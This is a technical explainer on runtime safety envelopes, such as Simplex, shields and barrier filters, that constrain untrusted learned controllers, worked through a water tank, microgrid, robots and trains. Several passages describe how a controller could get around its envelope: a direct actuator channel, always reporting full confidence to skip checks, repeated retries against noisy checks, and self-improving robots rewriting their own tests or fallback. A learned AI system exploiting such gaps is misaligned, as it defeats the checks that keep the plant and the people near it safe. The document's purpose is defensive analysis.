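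The rule for returning control does not affect safety, so Damare and colleagues used a heuristic. The learned controller regains control when *B* is large enough that it would stay positive for a chosen number of periods at its current rate of change.

The test system was a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The envelope had to keep the output voltage of the solar panels' inverter within 3% of 480 volts, and checked it every 3.2 milliseconds. The learned controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, was used because it brought the voltage to its target in about 30% less time than the fallback.

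To measure how early the envelope intervenes, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the envelope switched to the fallback after an average of 127.4 periods. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 periods, about three periods (9 milliseconds) later.

They also searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which the network would choose a dangerous command, and found five to eight for each of three versions of the microgrid. All of them led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the envelope. A test set of 1,000 random states would probably have missed them all.

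A microgrid is a hybrid plant, since its battery follows different equations when charging and discharging. The 2022 method does not yet cover switches between these modes, and the experiments included only runs in which the battery stayed in one mode. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues, 2017) handles hybrid plants, but its decision module must compute the reachable states at every check.

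### The cost of a small recoverable set

Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set, so they use a smaller set that they can verify, and the envelope has to treat every state outside it as unrecoverable. Suppose the tank's engineers could verify the fallback only from levels between 3 m and 7 m. The envelope would then have to close the valve at 6.7 m and open it at 3.2 m. The learned controller would operate over a 3.5 m range instead of 7.5 m, however well it performed at the other levels.

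Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a small neural network to control an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid around the upright position. They measured the pendulum's state with a number that is 0 at the ellipsoid's centre and 1 at its edge, and that takes under half a microsecond to compute. The safe controller takes over at 1 and gives control back at 0.1, about a third of the way from the centre to the edge. It also takes over if the network's output is late. The network runs under Linux, and a separate real-time system on the same chip runs the monitor every 2 milliseconds.

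This monitor checks the pendulum's current state, but the admission condition applies to the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the true recoverable set before the monitor reacts. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. Safety therefore depends on the margin between the ellipsoid and the true set, which nobody has proved is always wide enough. On the tank, where the recoverable set extends to the limit, checking only the current state would admit "open" at 8.95 m and let the water rise to 9.25 m.

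Computing more of the recoverable set during operation can reduce the waste. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) starts from a region verified in advance and extends it at run time with further reachability analysis. Its case studies include autonomous driving on a race track. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) object that such run-time proofs may take too long, and in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* they move the heavy computation back to the design stage.

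Jäger and colleagues' robot has to stay within 1 m of a path. Whether a fallback can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends, so a recoverable set valid for every bend is small. They therefore compute a separate set for each range of curvatures, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While driving, the envelope looks up the bends ahead and keeps only the states that belong to all the corresponding sets. On a straight stretch, it can ignore the restrictions for sharp corners. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

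The robot also had two fallbacks, a slower one and a faster one, and the envelope allowed a command if either could recover from the result. In simulations with deliberate steering faults, having both fallbacks let the robot stray slightly farther from its path before the envelope stepped in, an average of 0.44 m compared with 0.41 m for the slower fallback alone and 0.39 m for the faster one alone.

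The simulated robot stayed within 1 m of the path in all 4,000 runs when it obeyed the equations used for the proof. With the same one-period prediction, the physical robot strayed more than 5 m from the path. Predicting 10 periods ahead still allowed three violations in the version with two fallbacks, and only a 15-period prediction kept every configuration within the limit. Jäger and colleagues found these figures by trial, so the longer prediction is an unproven safety margin. They propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the verified model.

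### How often the envelope intervenes

Damare and colleagues recorded no interventions when they compared their trained network with the fallback over 300 runs of 10 seconds, which involved more than 900,000 checks. The training probably helped, since the network lost 1,000 points for each command that would have triggered a switch and gained 100 for reaching the target voltage. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, a network trained to imitate a human driver needed three interventions in three runs, not counting those at the start and end of the track. The longest lasted about a second.

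These counts depend as much on the controllers as on the envelopes, because a cautious controller rarely triggers even a strict envelope. The dummy controller in the microgrid is more informative about the envelope because it pushes towards the limit every time.

The equivalent for the tank is a controller that always proposes "open". The water then stays near the upper threshold, so it must fall as much as it rises over time. If it rises at rate *r* and falls at rate *s*, the envelope must keep the valve closed for a fraction *r*/(*r* + *s*) of the time. With the tank's rates, this fraction is between a third and three quarters.

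The valve may also wear from moving every few seconds. If the water rises at 0.3 metres per second and falls at 0.1, the envelope repeatedly opens the valve for one second and closes it for three. A Simplex architecture can reduce this wear by leaving the fallback in control for longer. If the fallback keeps the valve closed until the level is down to 8 m, the cycle lasts 12 seconds instead of 4, with the valve closed for the same share of the time. But a good controller that strays to 8.7 m just once then loses control for 4 to 10 seconds.

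A shield usually intervenes for one check at a time, but it intervenes earlier if its cells are coarse. Barrier filters make smaller corrections, sometimes far from the limit. With *k* = 0.1 per second, the tank's filter would start reducing a command of 0.3 at 6 m. Jäger and colleagues add that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch a filter's constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. A ModelPlex monitor can intervene at any tank level, because it also responds when the plant departs from its model.

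Some designs pass information to the learned controller so that it can avoid the fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier architecture, Neural Simplex, that does this for low-level control. The paper extends this cooperation to perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data.

### How bisimulation avoids needless restriction

Any over-approximation of the plant that keeps the command names and accepts only commands the plant accepts can support a safe envelope. But each false alarm makes the envelope refuse a harmless command. With half-metre cells, the tank's shield leaves the learned controller only the range from 1.5 m to 8.5 m.

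The 163-state bisimulation leaves the learned controller the full 7.5 m because it gives no false alarms. The extra half metre requires a table with 163 entries instead of 18.

*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) shows how much of this advantage remains when the match is only approximate. In the paper, a safety controller is a rule that permits a set of commands in each state. One controller is more permissive than another if, in every state, it permits every command the other does. Every combination of plant and limits has a single most permissive safety controller. A program can find it by repeated deletion, as for a shield, and will always finish if the number of safe states is finite.

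Suppose an abstraction matches the tank with precision ε. Girard's method has three steps:

1. Tighten the limits by ε.
2. Find the most permissive safety controller for the abstraction within the tighter limits.
3. In each state of the real plant, permit every command that this controller permits in at least one matching abstract state.

The envelope can safely accept a command if even one matching state of the abstraction permits it. Whatever the plant does next, the abstraction has a matching step from that state to a state that still has a permitted command, so the plant's next state has one too. This envelope needs no memory and does not have to run the abstraction alongside the plant.

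Girard proves that this envelope permits everything that the plant's most permissive safety controller would permit if the limits were tighter by 2ε. With a precision ε of 0.1 m, the tightened limits on the tank's level are 1.2 m and 8.8 m. The envelope therefore allows "open" at least up to 8.5 m and "close" at least down to 1.4 m, which is at most 0.2 m more restrictive at each end than the most permissive controller for the original limits. With an exact bisimulation, ε is zero, so the envelope permits everything that controller does.

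The bound on how much the envelope can needlessly forbid depends on the plant being able to match the abstraction's steps. A safety proof can usually do without this half of the bisimulation.

An engineer can also measure the loss without knowing the ideal envelope. Repeating the calculation with limits wider by ε gives a second, larger set of permitted commands. No safe envelope could permit a command outside this larger set, so the only commands in doubt are those in the second set but not the first.

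## The argument for safety under any controller

The proof that the tank's envelope works does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands. The same reasoning applies to any plant and envelope that meet four premises.

Let *P* be the real plant, *M* the engineers' model of it, *E* the envelope with its fallback, and *C* the learned controller. Let *K* be the universal controller, a model that may issue any command the interface permits at any permitted time.

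1. *C* ≼ *K*. The universal controller simulates the learned one, and the interface alone is enough to prove it.
2. *K* ∥ *E* ∥ *M* has no reachable unsafe state.
3. *P* ≼ *M*, with command names kept, and the real plant can carry out every command the fallback may send.
4. Composition preserves simulation.

Applying premise 4 first to the controller and then to the plant gives

*C* ∥ *E* ∥ *P* ≼ *K* ∥ *E* ∥ *P* ≼ *K* ∥ *E* ∥ *M*.

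Every run of the real loop therefore has a matching run of the model on the right. By premise 2 that run contains no unsafe state, so the real loop is safe.

The second half of premise 3 prevents an empty proof. A tank whose valve cannot close may pass the simulation test because its model has no "close" step. Premise 4 holds here because the components interact through labelled steps at the checks and do not share the water level continuously.

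### The universal controller

At each check of the sampled tank, a controller receives a level reading and then proposes "open", "close" or nothing. *K* has a single state, accepts every reading, and returns to that state after any of the three options.

The proof of premise 1 pairs every state of *C* with the single state of *K*. At each check, *C* takes one of the three options, so *K* has a step with the same label, and the two resulting states are again a pair. The proof doesn't depend on how *C* works internally, so it still holds if *C* chooses at random, keeps learning while it runs, or is replaced by a different controller partway through.

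The controller's options in the model must include sending no command. Otherwise, a crashed controller would have no step at the next check, and the model would stop there while real water kept flowing. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a controller stuck in an infinite loop and suggests a time limit, after which the envelope assumes a default command.

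Because *K* has only one state, it does not increase the number of joint states. So checking premise 2 takes the same effort however many weights the learned controller has.

*K* also respects the interface, so it is one of the controllers the safety claim covers. The loop is therefore safe with every permitted controller exactly when it is safe with *K*. If premise 2 fails on an accurate plant model, some sequence of proposals can make the loop unsafe despite the envelope, although the learned controller may never produce that sequence.

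If the plant model is only an over-approximation, the failure may be a false alarm. A bisimulation between *P* and *M* rules out false alarms, and this is the only place where bisimulation helps. For the controller, the argument requires only that *K* simulate *C*. The converse does not hold, because a trained controller never makes most of the choices open to *K*.

Differential dynamic logic can express the universal controller and the envelope in one line. The program assigns an arbitrary value to the command and then applies a test that only admissible values pass. The ModelPlex water tank has this form, as does an earlier water tank in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014).

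Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, apply the method to a train that must stop before a point *e* on the track. In each control cycle of up to *T* seconds, the train either brakes at rate *B* or accelerates at rate *A*. From position *x* and speed *v*, it may accelerate only if

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for the whole cycle and then braked. At 20 metres per second, with both rates at 1 m/s² and a one-second cycle, the train covers 20.5 m while accelerating and another 220.5 m while braking, so it may accelerate only if at least 241 m remain. The proof uses the invariant that the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. Braking needs no test, so the controller always has an option. Reinforcement learning can then choose among the allowed actions to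 save time or energy without changing the proof.

### Paths around the envelope

Premise 1 depends on an accurate description of the interface. In the tank's model, the controller's labels are "propose open" and "propose close", and it shares them only with the envelope. The valve responds to "open" and "close", which only the envelope can send. If a cable lets the controller send "open" directly to the valve, *K* must have that label too. Premise 2 then fails, because *K* can hold the valve open until the tank overflows.

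Wan and colleagues require that the controller have no channel to the actuator except through the safety envelope, an assumption they call no bypass. If the controller can write to the actuator directly with probability *p*, the chance that a dangerous command gets through is at least *p* times the rate at which the controller issues such commands. For an arbitrary controller, that rate can be as high as 1.

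A controller can also get around the envelope by influencing its decisions. Wan and colleagues describe a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence, so a controller that always reports full confidence bypasses the envelope without any extra wiring. Other uses of the controller's output are harmless. For example, the controller can suggest a list of commands, and the envelope can permit only those on the list that the envelope itself has certified. The list can then only shrink the permitted set.

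A safety envelope can fail together with the controller if they share parts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that this can happen when a safety filter uses the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner. Sharing a computer creates a similar risk. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller, so an operating system fault can crash the decision module and leave the plant unprotected. *S3A* (2012) describes a later version that puts the decision module and fallback on a separate chip, but Gao and colleagues point out that a shared power supply can still disable both sides.

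The envelope must also be switched on, and its commands must take priority at the actuator. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, found that the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not assign priority between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A correct safety proof for that braking system would still not have applied to the car, because the system was not part of the control loop.

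### Unlimited switching

The tank's proof is by induction on checks, and it covers all future time only because the checks are a second apart. If the controller could halve the interval between switches each time, as in the earlier example, an induction on switches would cover infinitely many switches but only the first two seconds.

Researchers call it Zeno behaviour when a hybrid model takes infinitely many discrete steps in a finite time. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) explains that this is a danger for proofs because the states a model can reach in finitely many steps may be fewer than those it can reach in finite time. The standard example is a bouncing ball whose bounces keep getting shorter. A step-by-step search follows each bounce in turn and never reaches the ball at rest, or anything that happens afterwards.

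No real valve can switch infinitely often in two seconds. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) calls such Zeno behaviour a by-product of abstraction and notes that many works assume it does not occur. This assumption is reasonable when engineers know the controller, but if the controller is arbitrary, something in the loop has to enforce it.

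An envelope can itself cause switching with no minimum time between switches. Suppose the envelope monitored the level continuously, closed the valve at 8.7 m and allowed "open" at any lower level. If the controller always proposed "open", the valve would close at 8.7 m and reopen as soon as the level dropped below that.

*Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) describes two remedies for chattering from earlier work on a water tank. One delays each switch slightly. The other is hysteresis, a gap between the levels at which the valve closes and reopens. If the valve closed at 8.7 m and reopened at 8.6 m, the water would need at least half a second to fall and a third of a second to rise again. But hysteresis limits only the switching that the water level triggers. The learned controller operates the valve between the two thresholds and could still switch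 it any number of times while the water hardly moved.

The sampled envelope uses the delay, acting on one proposal per second and ignoring the rest, so a controller that sends a thousand proposals in a second moves the valve at most once. After *n* checks, *n* seconds have passed, so the induction covers all future time.

### Wrong rates and slow valves

Premises 2 and 4 are mathematical, but premise 3 is a claim about a physical tank, and only measurement can support it. As the previous section showed, water that rises at 0.4 metres per second instead of the modelled maximum of 0.3 can reach 9.1 metres before the next check.

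A slow valve causes a similar overflow. If the water is almost at 9 m when the envelope signals the valve to close, and the valve takes half a second to respond, the water rises another 0.15 m, to about 9.15 m.

The remedy for both errors is to include them in the model. If the water can rise at up to *r* metres per second and the valve takes *d* seconds to respond, the upper threshold becomes 9 − *r*(1 + *d*) metres.

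| Largest inflow rate and valve delay | Highest level with the threshold at 8.7 m | Threshold that restores the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s, no delay | 9 m | 8.7 m |
| 0.4 m/s, no delay | 9.1 m | 8.6 m |
| 0.3 m/s, 0.5 s | 9.15 m | 8.55 m |
| 0.4 m/s, 0.5 s | 9.3 m | 8.4 m |

The two errors add 0.1 m and 0.15 m separately but 0.3 m together, because the faster inflow also continues during the delay. An engineer who tested each fault on its own and added the results would set the threshold 5 cm too high.

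Margins work for these errors because the fallback still lowers the water once the valve has closed. No margin is enough if the closed valve leaks faster than the tank drains, because closing it no longer stops the water from rising. Even at 1 cm per second, the level would eventually pass any limit.

Real tanks have failed in both ways. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, which led to an explosion. Human supervisors controlled the filling, and an independent high-level switch was supposed to close the inlet valves if the level rose too high. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report on the causes, explains that the level gauge had stuck, and that the switch did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline had risen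 from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button shown on the control screen.

More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the resulting explosion and fire injured over 40 people. A margin could have absorbed the faster flow and the slow closing of the valves, which the regulators thought might have taken several minutes. Even at the higher rate, five minutes of inflow is 75 cubic metres, little more than 1% of the tank's capacity. But no margin would have made up for a switch that didn't work and a stop button that wasn't connected.

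A monitor like ModelPlex can detect that the plant no longer fits its model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives such monitors for plants with inexact sensors and actuators. But the warning can come too late. If the pressure first jumps when the level is just below 8.7 m, the first evidence is a reading of almost 9.1 m.

Feng and colleagues use measurements to make an envelope less restrictive over time. In one version of their train, the actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The envelope is based only on the braking rate guaranteed by a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If full braking is *u* = −1 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.7 m/s². The train then needs 286 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 200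 m if it braked exactly as commanded. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the distance falls to 222 m.

The proof holds for any values of the bounds, so the envelope can update them during operation. Since the measurements are noisy, the bounds are statistical and the guarantee is probabilistic. The guarantee also depends on the formula being right, and a train on wet rails whose brakes lose force at high speed may not fit it for any fixed θ and φ.

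### An arbitrary fallback

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues extend the argument to an unverified fallback. In their architecture, the learned controller proposes a command, and a second, unverified controller extends it into a sequence of commands. A decision module then checks whether the plant would stay safe under every possible disturbance if it followed the sequence and then repeated the last command forever. If so, the module stores the new sequence. Otherwise, it keeps the old one. Either way, the plant receives the first command of the stored sequence, and the module keeps the rest for the next step.

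Mehmood and colleagues prove by a short induction that their system is safe whatever either controller outputs. The stored command sequence is safe at the start, the decision module replaces it only with another safe sequence, and what remains after each command is still safe. In one case study, neural networks guided 15 simulated F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the decision module the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate plant model, so premise 3 is still needed.

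The method works where a plant can stop or hold a pattern, as when aircraft fly in circles that do not cross, but it does not work for the tank. The uncertainty in how fast the water level changes is 0.2 metres per second with the valve open and 0.1 with it closed, so under any fixed sequence of commands the range of possible levels grows by at least 0.1 m every second. After 80 seconds it is at least 8 m wide, which is the whole safe range, and it keeps growing, so the tank's fallback has to read the level and respond to it.

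### Certifying a set of commands

The simulation argument assumes that the envelope's check is always right. But many checks are statistical, for example because they use noisy measurements or a limited number of simulated futures. Wan and colleagues show that such checks can fail badly if the controller is allowed to try again after a refusal.

In their example, every available command is dangerous. The envelope tests each proposal with a separate noisy measurement and has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting it. The controller submits one proposal after another and executes the first that passes. With ten independent tries, the probability that a dangerous command gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. With fifty, it is about 0.92. The controller need not be designed to defeat the envelope, since planners often generate many candidates and retry after a rejection.

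The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Number of tries | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 |

The tank could have this fault too. Suppose the level is 8.9 m and the envelope takes a fresh reading for every proposal, with a 5% chance that the reading comes out below 8.7 m. A controller that proposes "open" ten times before the next check then has a 40% chance of getting it accepted at least once. The envelope can avoid this by taking one reading per check and using it to compute the full set of permitted commands, either "close" alone or both commands. Repeating a proposal does not change the set, so the risk stays at 5% per check.

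The first theorem of Wan and colleagues generalizes this remedy. They call a command viable if it keeps the plant safe and leaves the fallback able to take over, which is the admission condition from the previous section. At each check, the envelope certifies a set of commands. The set is sound if every command in it is viable.

The first part of the theorem shows that, in a single check, the highest probability with which any controller can get a non-viable command executed equals the probability that the certified set is unsound, meaning that it contains a non-viable command. No controller can exceed this probability, because only commands in the set can pass the check. A controller that knows the true state can reach it by picking a non-viable command whenever the set contains one. A guarantee that covers every controller therefore has to bound the probability of an error anywhere in the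 set.

The second part covers a run of *T* checks and needs three assumptions:

- **No bypass.** The controller can affect the plant only through commands in the certified set.
- **A design-time certificate.** Except with probability at most η, the plant stays safe as long as every executed proposal is viable and the fallback takes over only while all earlier sets were sound. The limit η must hold for every controller.
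- **Selection regularity.** This is a technical condition on infinite sets of commands, and it holds automatically when there are finitely many, as with "open" and "close".

Let α*ₜ* be an upper bound on the probability that the set at check *t* is unsound, whatever has happened before and whichever controller is running. Then

probability of a safety violation within *T* checks ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*ₜ* + η, with the sum running to *t* = *T*.

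A violation can occur only if the certificate fails or a set is unsound, so the total risk is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. This bound does not change if someone replaces the controller during the run, even with one designed to cause harm, because a worse controller only makes the fallback act more often.

Because the risks of each check add up, the guarantee is useful only for a limited time. With a risk of one in a million per check, an hour of one-second checks adds at most 0.36% to the bound. After a year, or 31.5 million checks, the sum is above 1 and the bound is uninformative. Keeping the year's contribution below 0.1% would require a risk of about 3 in 100 billion per check.

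Wan and colleagues avoid this sum by making the admission step deterministic. The envelope keeps a set of states that the plant might be in and certifies only commands that are viable in all of them. The bound then becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside that set during the run. For a tank with an exact level sensor, Γ is zero, so the bound is η. Their second theorem proves a limit on what any envelope can achieve when its sensors cannot distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

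The theorem is a probabilistic counterpart of the four premises. Wan and colleagues allow controllers that know the true state, all the noise so far and the certified set, and this class corresponds to *K*. But the theorem assumes premises 2 and 3 as part of the design-time certificate, which fails with probability η. Even with perfect set certification, a tank can still flood if η doesn't account for a stuck valve.

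Estimating η from past operation is risky because η must hold for every controller. Suppose rapid valve movements cause pressure surges in the supply pipe. The chance of an inflow above 0.3 metres per second then depends on how the controller moves the valve. Records from years of gentle operation would give too low a figure for a controller that switches at every check.

The theorem also assumes a single envelope on the path to the actuators. Suppose the tank's drain had its own controller and envelope, and the level was 1.3 m. The inlet's envelope would admit "close", because at the normal outflow the water falls by at most 0.2 m before the next check. The drain's envelope might admit doubling the outflow, because the open inlet would offset it. Together, the two commands can lower the level to 0.9 m. A single envelope that certified pairs of commands would reject this pair.

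## What fails when the controller has no description

The universal controller can stand in for a learned controller that nobody has described, and that is enough for safety. But operators usually also want the level to return to its target and a simulation of the plant to predict its behavior. Both depend on how the controller chooses its commands.

### Secret, too large or still changing

The operators may lack a description because the supplier keeps the controller secret. They then see only its commands. The supplier could still analyse the weights and give them a result, such as a limit on how sharply the command changes with the water level, but they would have to trust that result.

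In other cases the weights are available, and they fully describe the controller because they determine every command. But the network is too large for the tools that analyse known networks, so nobody can draw the needed conclusion from the weights.

A controller may also change after approval. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that update themselves from experience. It divides such a robot into a part that performs tasks and an improvement procedure that rewrites this part. The procedure tests each proposed change and decides whether to keep it, and in the most ambitious designs it can also rewrite its own test. Zhou and colleagues found no robot that meets their full definition of recursive self-improvement, but report substantial progress on robots that improve at their tasks.

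An envelope's proof remains valid after any number of updates, as long as no update can alter the envelope. This condition needs checking because Zhou and colleagues include recovery logic and controller code among the things an update may change. If an engineer stored the fallback with the robot's other recovery routines, the robot could rewrite it.

| Why the description is missing | What exists | What could replace it |
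|---|---|---|
| The controller is secret | weights that only the supplier can read | a result from the supplier, or an enforced limit |
| The controller is too large | weights that nobody can analyse | a smaller network, a better tool, or an enforced limit |
| The controller will change | a description of one version | a new analysis after each update, or an enforced limit |

### Safety without progress

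Suppose the operators want the level to return to 5 m regularly, so that the tank can absorb a surge in supply or demand. If the controller always commands "open", the water climbs to the upper threshold and then stays between 8.5 and 9 m. The level is safe but never returns to 5 m, so the tank does not provide the buffer the operators want.

The simulation argument cannot rule this out. In the model with the universal controller, some runs return to 5 m, but others never do because the controller can always hold the valve open. A run that returns in the model does not imply one in the real loop, because the learned controller may never make the choices in that run. If every run of the model returned to 5 m, the real loop would too, provided it never got stuck.

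A bisimulation of the whole loop would preserve both kinds of statement, but it would require a model that allows exactly what the real controller might do. Building that model requires a description of the controller.

The envelope can guarantee some progress by itself, for example by handing control to the fallback whenever the level has not crossed 5 m for ten minutes. The fallback brings the water to 5 m within about 40 seconds from anywhere in the safe range, so the level would cross 5 m at least every 11 minutes under any controller. This guarantee comes entirely from the fallback and can be no better than the fallback's performance.

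*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the shield intervened at every step of a task, so the fallback replaced the learned controller entirely. The system stayed perfectly safe and earned the maximum reward of 1,000 for remaining in a healthy state.

A stronger guarantee is possible if we know something about how well the controller learned its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes a command only if that command could take the plant out of the largest recoverable set. The tank's envelope almost fits this definition. The paper proves that if a controller scores within ε of the best possible behind the filter, the filtered controller is also within ε of the best safe controller.

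The core of the proof shows that the best score with the filter equals the best score among safe controllers. It is at least as high because the filter leaves safe controllers unchanged, and it cannot be higher because the filter makes every controller safe.

The theorem assumes that the plant's probabilities do not change over time and that the controller is close to optimal. Nobody can establish the second assumption from the interface alone. Oh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the filter. But the buyer of a secret controller does not know which algorithm produced it or whether training converged.

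### The missing gain

Girard's bound on the distance between two trajectories includes the term (γ/λ)*D*, where *D* is the largest difference between their commands. Take the tank whose outflow grows with its level, with λ = 1 per second and γ = 0.5. Suppose a constant inflow keeps the level near 5 m, and the learned controller adjusts it with a command *u* between 0 and 1:

d*h*/d*t* = 4.75 − *h* + 0.5*u*.

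Suppose an engineer runs a simulation next to the real tank, each with its own copy of the controller. If the two levels differ slightly, the copies may send opposite commands, since nothing in the interface prevents it. *D* is then 1, and the two levels can be 0.5 m apart even after the initial gap has died out. This 0.5 m bound cannot be improved without further information, because a tank that always receives 0 settles at 4.75 m and one that always receives 1 settles at 5.25 m.

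The missing information is the controller's own gain *L*, the most that its command can change per metre of difference in level. For a controller that reacts only to the current level, the commands differ by at most *L* times the gap *V*, so

d*V*/d*t* ≤ −(λ − γ*L*)*V*.

The gap closes if γ*L* < λ, which here means *L* < 2. This is the small-gain condition with the controller as one of the components. With *L* = 1, an initial gap of 0.4 m shrinks to 0.15 m after 2 seconds. But a controller that sends 0 at 6.20 m and 1 at 6.21 m has a gain of at least 100, and an unknown controller may have no finite gain.

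Feeding both tanks the same recorded command makes the term *D* zero, so the gap closes at the tank's own rate, whatever produced the recording. The engineer has to record the command that reached the valve rather than the controller's proposal, because near a threshold one envelope may pass a proposal that the other blocks.

The safety argument doesn't need the controller's gain either, because it compares the plant and the model under the same commands. But a replay shows only how the tank responds to those commands, not which commands the controller will send in the future.

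Separate copies can drift even further apart on the constant-rate tank, which has no decay to pull them together. If both tanks start at 5 m, ten seconds of "open" in one and "close" in the other can leave the levels at 8 m and 3 m.

### Enforced and assumed limits

Some safety proofs need a controller that is more restricted than the universal one. In the earlier example of pressure surges from rapid valve movements, suppose the inflow stays within 0.3 metres per second only if the valve moves at most once every 5 seconds. The proof then depends on that limit on valve movements.

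A filter can enforce the limit by holding the valve still for 5 seconds after each movement. The proof then covers every controller again, but the filter also delays the fallback. Once the valve opens, the water can rise by 1.5 m before the valve can close, so the envelope must block opening at 7.5 m or above. Similarly, it must block closing at 2 m or below. A valve that has been open for 5 seconds may stay open up to 8.7 m, as before.

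Exempting the fallback from the delay would restore the original thresholds, but an emergency movement could then cause the surge that the proof excludes.

The alternative is to verify that the controller respects the limit, which requires a description of the controller. In this example, that verification would not be enough, because the fallback might close the valve a second after the controller had opened it. The limit therefore has to apply to the valve, whichever component moves it.

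A confidence estimate is a weaker basis than either enforcement or verification. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a monitor estimates how much to trust the learned policy on the current input and sets the filter's caution accordingly. If the least cautious setting is safe for every controller, a wrong estimate can only reduce performance. Otherwise, safety depends on the estimate being right, which is an assumption about the controller that nothing enforces.

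### Two safe tanks that fail together

Two connected tanks can be unsafe even if each has a correct envelope. Suppose tank 1's envelope opens an emergency drain at 8.7 m, and the drained water flows through tank 2's inlet valve. The drain raises the level in tank 2 by 0.5 m/s, but the proof for tank 2 holds only for rises of at most 0.3 m/s.

At one check, the level in tank 2 is just below 8.7 m, so its envelope admits "open". Tank 1 reaches its own threshold at the same moment, and its drain opens. A second later, the level in tank 2 is almost 9.2 m, although both envelopes worked as their designers intended.

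Lowering the threshold in tank 2 to 8.5 m would protect tank 2 but not tank 1. Once tank 2's valve closes, the drain has nowhere to discharge, and tank 1 loses its fallback when that fallback is most needed. Whether tank 1 is recoverable therefore depends on how much room is left in tank 2.

Tests with moderate controllers may never reveal this fault, because the drain opens only when tank 1 is nearly full. A learned controller that tends to keep tank 1 full could trigger the fault every few seconds.

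Swikir and Zamani design each local controller on the assumption that its neighbours meet their own specifications. That assumption would not have helped here, because tank 1 was meeting its specification, a level between 1 m and 9 m, when it flooded tank 2. The specification left out tank 1's outflow, which tank 2 depends on. In Swikir and Zamani's building, each room's specification limits its temperature, which is also what affects the neighbouring rooms. If the contract for tank 1 had listed its outflow, the connection check of Müller and colleagues would have found the mismatch between 0.5 and 0.3.

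### Shields for several learning controllers

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) presents a method for plants with several learning controllers, called agents. The method computes a separate shield for each agent from a small model containing only the variables that agent can observe. The shields do not communicate during operation.

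One of their examples is a simulated platoon of ten cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and agents drive the other nine. Each gap between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 m. For most of the cars, no shield can guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit them. A collision stops both cars, and the car that was hit can then no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

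Brorholt and colleagues solve this by ordering the shields from the back of the platoon to the front. The last car's shield assumes nothing about the other agents and guarantees that this car will never hit the one ahead. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and gives a similar one to the car ahead of it. Each shield relies only on earlier ones, so the reasoning is not circular.

The program computes the agents' shields before the agents have learned anything, whereas a standard assume-guarantee proof starts with components that already exist. The program therefore computes each shield against the most permissive behaviour that satisfies the earlier guarantees. The actual shields and agents can only remove possibilities from that behaviour, which cannot create an unsafe run. The method also works for agents whose workings are secret or changing, because the shields enforce everything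 that the proof assumes about the agents.

Computing one shield for the whole platoon was impractical. With only three cars, the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the computation took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields.

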